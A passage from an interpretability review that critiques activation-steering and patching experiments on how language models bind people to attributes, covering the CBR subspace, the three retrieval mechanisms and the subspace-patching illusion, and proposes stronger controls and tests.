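In both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, accuracy falls sharply as α increases when the intervention uses the CBR directions, but hardly changes when it uses the random ones. The paper calls this strong evidence that the models use the CBR subspace.

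The comparison shows that not every edit of this kind harms the model. We should expect this, because a random direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of the variance, so a push along it is likely to have little effect.

The same holds if we count the directions the model uses instead of measuring the variance. Suppose that later layers rely on 100 directions to answer the question. On average, a random vector has 100/4,096 of its squared length in those directions, so its component there is about 16 per cent as long as the whole vector. It would have to be more than six times as long as a vector lying entirely within those directions to cause the same displacement there. We would therefore see a flat line for random directions if the CBR directions were special, if they were just two of the hundred, or if they mattered because they mark the tone of the passage.

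The two edits may also differ in size. Both formulas use the coefficients W_CBR h, so the edits have about the same length only if the rows of the two matrices do. The paper describes the second matrix only as randomly generated. If its rows are shorter, the control edit is smaller, which makes the control even weaker.

A stronger control would use directions matched in variance, like those proposed for the similarity heatmaps, and add a vector of the same length. If accuracy still fell much further for the CBR directions, their high variance would not explain the difference. This comparison is also imperfect, because a direction can have high variance but carry little relevant information, like the two dominant components that Holmström and colleagues found.

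A researcher can also fit PLS to a different property of the same tokens, such as each city's continent in the city stories, which is unrelated to the person or the relation. Perturbing that direction may also lower accuracy, so the researcher should compare the types of error. If the CBR directions hold addresses, moving Jose's "Berlin" along them should make the model answer with other cities from the story, especially those in neighbouring cells. Moving it along the continent direction should more often produce cities that the story does not mention.

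Feng and Steinhardt's random vectors have the same weakness, but their conclusion depends less on those vectors because their edit produced a specific wrong answer and a second edit reversed the effect. The only predicted effect of the CBR perturbation is a drop in accuracy.

### Steering the question

The third CBR experiment also predicts specific answers. Dai and colleagues compute the average step from one index to the next within the subspace and add it to a token:

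s = average of (W hⱼ₊₁ − W hⱼ)

h* = hⱼ + αWᵀs

Here hⱼ is the activation of a token with index *j*. The edit changes the activations of three tokens in the question: the example attribute ("Perm"), the person asked about ("Jose") and the final word ("to"). The hypothesis is that the model takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the person, combines them at the final word, and retrieves the attribute in the corresponding cell.

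In the paper's example, a question pairs a table with Australia, where the table was manufactured, and the task is to name the country that pairs with a brush in the same way. Without an edit, the answer is China, where the brush was manufactured. Moving "Australia" from relation 1 to relation 2 should change the answer to France, where the brush was designed. In all five domains and both models, such edits lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer the edit should produce. They did the same for shuffled and shortened stories, and for the original tables.

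This is the study's best causal evidence, but it is limited. The researchers searched for a value of α between 0.4 and 1.6 but do not describe running the same search on a control direction. They also report changes in logits rather than how often the model switched to the predicted answer.

The interpretation is fairly secure for the entity index. The average step from entity 1 to entity 2 covers many names in random order, so the names' meanings cancel out, leaving information about where the person appears in the text.

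The same conclusion does not follow for the relation index. Index and meaning apparently coincide in the main stories, so the average difference also contains any difference in meaning between the two relations, such as *born in* and *lives in*. Even if the subspace encoded only meaning, adding this average difference to "Perm" would still lead the model from one kind of fact to the next. Repeating the test on shuffled stories does not separate index from meaning, because they still coincide there.

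An experiment on attention heads has the same limitation. Dai and colleagues swapped the cities in the story so that Sean came from Perm and lived in Phoenix, while Jose was born in Berlin and lived in Austin. The answer is still Berlin, but its relation index changes from 2 to 1. They copied the output of one head at a time from this run into the original and found that a small set of heads, mainly in the middle layers, affected the answer's logit. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling random ones. Keeping the answer the same controls well for word identity, but the swap also changes the relation from living in Berlin to being born there.

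The interventions are good evidence that models use ranks to choose between people or boxes. They also indicate that the model uses the relation axis to choose between relations, but they do not show whether a position on that axis stands for an order or a meaning.

### An intervention that would test meaning

If a subspace represents relation meaning and the model uses it, small errors in the subspace should make the model confuse relations with similar meanings. If the subspace holds only an index, the same errors should make the model confuse relations that are adjacent in the text. To separate these predictions, the text would keep similar relations apart, as in "Eric was born in Portland, adores Dallas, grew up in Boston and longs to visit Chicago." It would first list another person's facts in the same order, to provide the example for the question.

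The researcher would ask for Eric's birthplace and move the example attribute by small, equal distances in many directions within the subspace. If the code is purely positional, the logit of "Dallas" should rise most among the wrong answers, because *adores* comes directly after *born in*. If the code represents meaning, the logit of "Boston" should rise most, because being born somewhere and growing up there are similar relations. The model may already favour one of these cities without any edit, so the researcher should measure the change in each logit. The researcher would also vary the order of the relations across texts, so that each pair is sometimes adjacent and sometimes not.

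It is also possible to move the two kinds of information separately. This requires a projection fitted to texts in which every relation appears equally often at every index. For relations *r* and *q* at index *k*, the two steps are

s_order = average of Wh(*r*, *k* + 1) − average of Wh(*r*, *k*)

s_meaning = average of Wh(*q*, *k*) − average of Wh(*r*, *k*)

The first vector changes the order and keeps the meaning, and the second does the reverse. Let *r* be *born in* and *q* be *grew up in*. The predicted answers to the question about Eric's birthplace are:

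| What the model uses in the subspace | After adding s_order | After adding s_meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Dallas | Portland |
| Meaning only | Portland | Boston |
| Both | Logit of Dallas rises | Logit of Boston rises |

If the subspace contains almost nothing about meaning, s_meaning will be close to zero, and scaling it up to the length of s_order would mainly amplify noise. If s_meaning is large but does not affect the answer, that would indicate that the subspace represents meaning but the model does not use that information for this question.

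### Position, words and pointers

Even when a model uses an index, it may also use other information, and steering one subspace does not show how much the rest contributes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed texts to measure these contributions separately. They distinguish three ways in which a model could answer "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and foods:

- The positional mechanism finds the number of Tim's group and retrieves the food from the group with that number.
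- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that comes from the answer word, "tea", and leads back to it.

In an ordinary text, all three give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran the model on pairs of texts and copied an activation from one run into the other:

| | Groups in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
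| Original text | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The researchers copied the whole activation of the question's last token from the second text into the same position in the original. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer. The question in the second text was about Ann, who was in the second group, so a positional signal would produce "jam", the food in the original's second group. A lexical signal would produce "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. A reflexive signal would produce "pie". If the activation had no influence, the answer would remain "tea".

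The exchange took place at the last layer before the answer word itself appears in the activation. The tests covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Two were tested on all ten tasks, which also included laboratory experiments, transport and entries in a Python dictionary.

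The positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle of a 20-group list. Many of the answers there that matched none of the three predictions came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal seems to blur rather than disappear. The blurring was weaker in shorter lists, even when they were padded to the length of a 20-group list, so the cause is mainly the number of groups.

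How much the other two mechanisms contribute depends on where the answer comes in its group. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", but it processed "Tim" before it reached "tea". The activation of "Tim" therefore cannot contain "tea", and the lexical mechanism fails. In these cases the models relied on the reflexive pointer. When the answer came last in its group, they relied mainly on the lexical mechanism.

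Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer is simply the answer word. They made the second text's answer a food absent from the original, such as cod. If the copied activation had already contained the answer, the model would have said "cod", but it did not. The model did say "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later. The earlier activation therefore seems to contain a pointer that the model can use only if its target is in the text.

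They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups P, L and R, the score for group *i* is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(*i*; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [*i* = L] + w_ref(R) · [*i* = R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on group P, with a width σ that varies with P. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. They estimated the weights from 150 interventions for every combination of P, L and R, and tested the formula on combinations they had held back.

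Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the result, which they published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), as 95 per cent agreement. This does not mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of the answers. It is a similarity score between the predicted and observed probabilities of each answer, where 1 means that they are identical. In the main test, on Gemma-2-2b with the music task, the average scores were:

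| Formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, with all the probability on one group | 0.44 |

The study emphasises the contrast between 0.95 and 0.44, but much of that gap comes from assuming that the positional signal is perfectly sharp. Allowing the signal to blur raises the position-only formula's score from 0.44 to 0.76, though the other two mechanisms are still necessary.

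The CBR stories have only three people with four facts each, few enough for positional retrieval to work well. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models may also use other mechanisms, whose contributions they did not measure. With 20 people, positions in the middle of the entity axis might be much less distinct, and steering along the axis might lead to several neighbouring people instead of one.

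The three-mechanism study does not test relation meaning, because the groups in each list state the same kind of fact. Its setup could, however, be used to test whether the pointers encode word meaning. When the pointer's target was missing from the text, the models mostly used position instead. If the pointer to "cod" encoded the kind of food rather than the word itself, a text that contained "trout" but not "cod" should make "trout" a more likely answer. The researchers did not sort the answers by their similarity to the missing word.

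### The subspace-patching illusion

Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced an entire activation, which is less precise than editing a few directions but keeps together values that occurred in a real run. Editing only a few directions can create combinations that the model never produces by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such an edit can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't normally use the subspace in its computation. One of the paper's examples is a fitted direction that only seems to encode the position of names.

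Three invented numbers are enough to show how this happens. Let *x* be 1 if a question concerns the first name in a text and −1 if it concerns the second. The activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

y = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The model answers with the first name if *y* is positive and the second if *y* is negative. In ordinary runs, only the third number affects the output. The first number also encodes *x*, so a probe could read *x* from it, but it has no effect on the output. The second number could have a large effect, but it is always 0.

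Replacing the component of the activation (1, 0, 1) along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from (−1, 0, −1) gives (0, −1, 1). The output is then y = −1, so the model switches to the second name. The first number determined the size of the edit, but the edit changed the output through the second number, which the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call such a route a dormant parallel pathway. Because of it, the switch can be mistaken for evidence that the direction encodes which name the question concerns. They argue that researchers need further evidence that the subspace they edit is the one the model uses, but they do not reject subspace interventions altogether.

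In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad because it can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, although they credit the examples with advancing the field. The three-number example suggests one reason the boundary may be hard to draw. The second number is dormant only in the texts the researcher happened to use. If it carried the same information in longer texts, a direction that included it might describe the model better.

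The risk depends on how the researcher finds the direction. A search for the direction that changes the output most would favour the second number in the example, because it has the largest weight. PLS and average differences would both give the direction (1, 0, 1), which excludes the second number because it never varies and so cannot help to predict anything. The CBR and binding-label vectors are therefore less exposed to this illusion than directions chosen for their effect on the output, such as those in Feng and colleagues' binding subspace.

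Even an edit along a familiar direction can mislead, because it can push the activation to values that do not occur in ordinary runs. The CBR perturbation does this when α is large, and the 2024 formula that quadruples the starting value may do so too. A researcher can check by comparing the edited activation with real ones. In the example, the illusory edit sets the second number to −1, which never happens in an ordinary run, while a genuine change from the first name to the second gives (−1, 0, −1), which does. For the CBR steering, a researcher can check whether a token moved from relation 1 to relation 2 lies among the activations of tokens that had relation 2 from the start, both in the five dimensions that the projection keeps and in the others.
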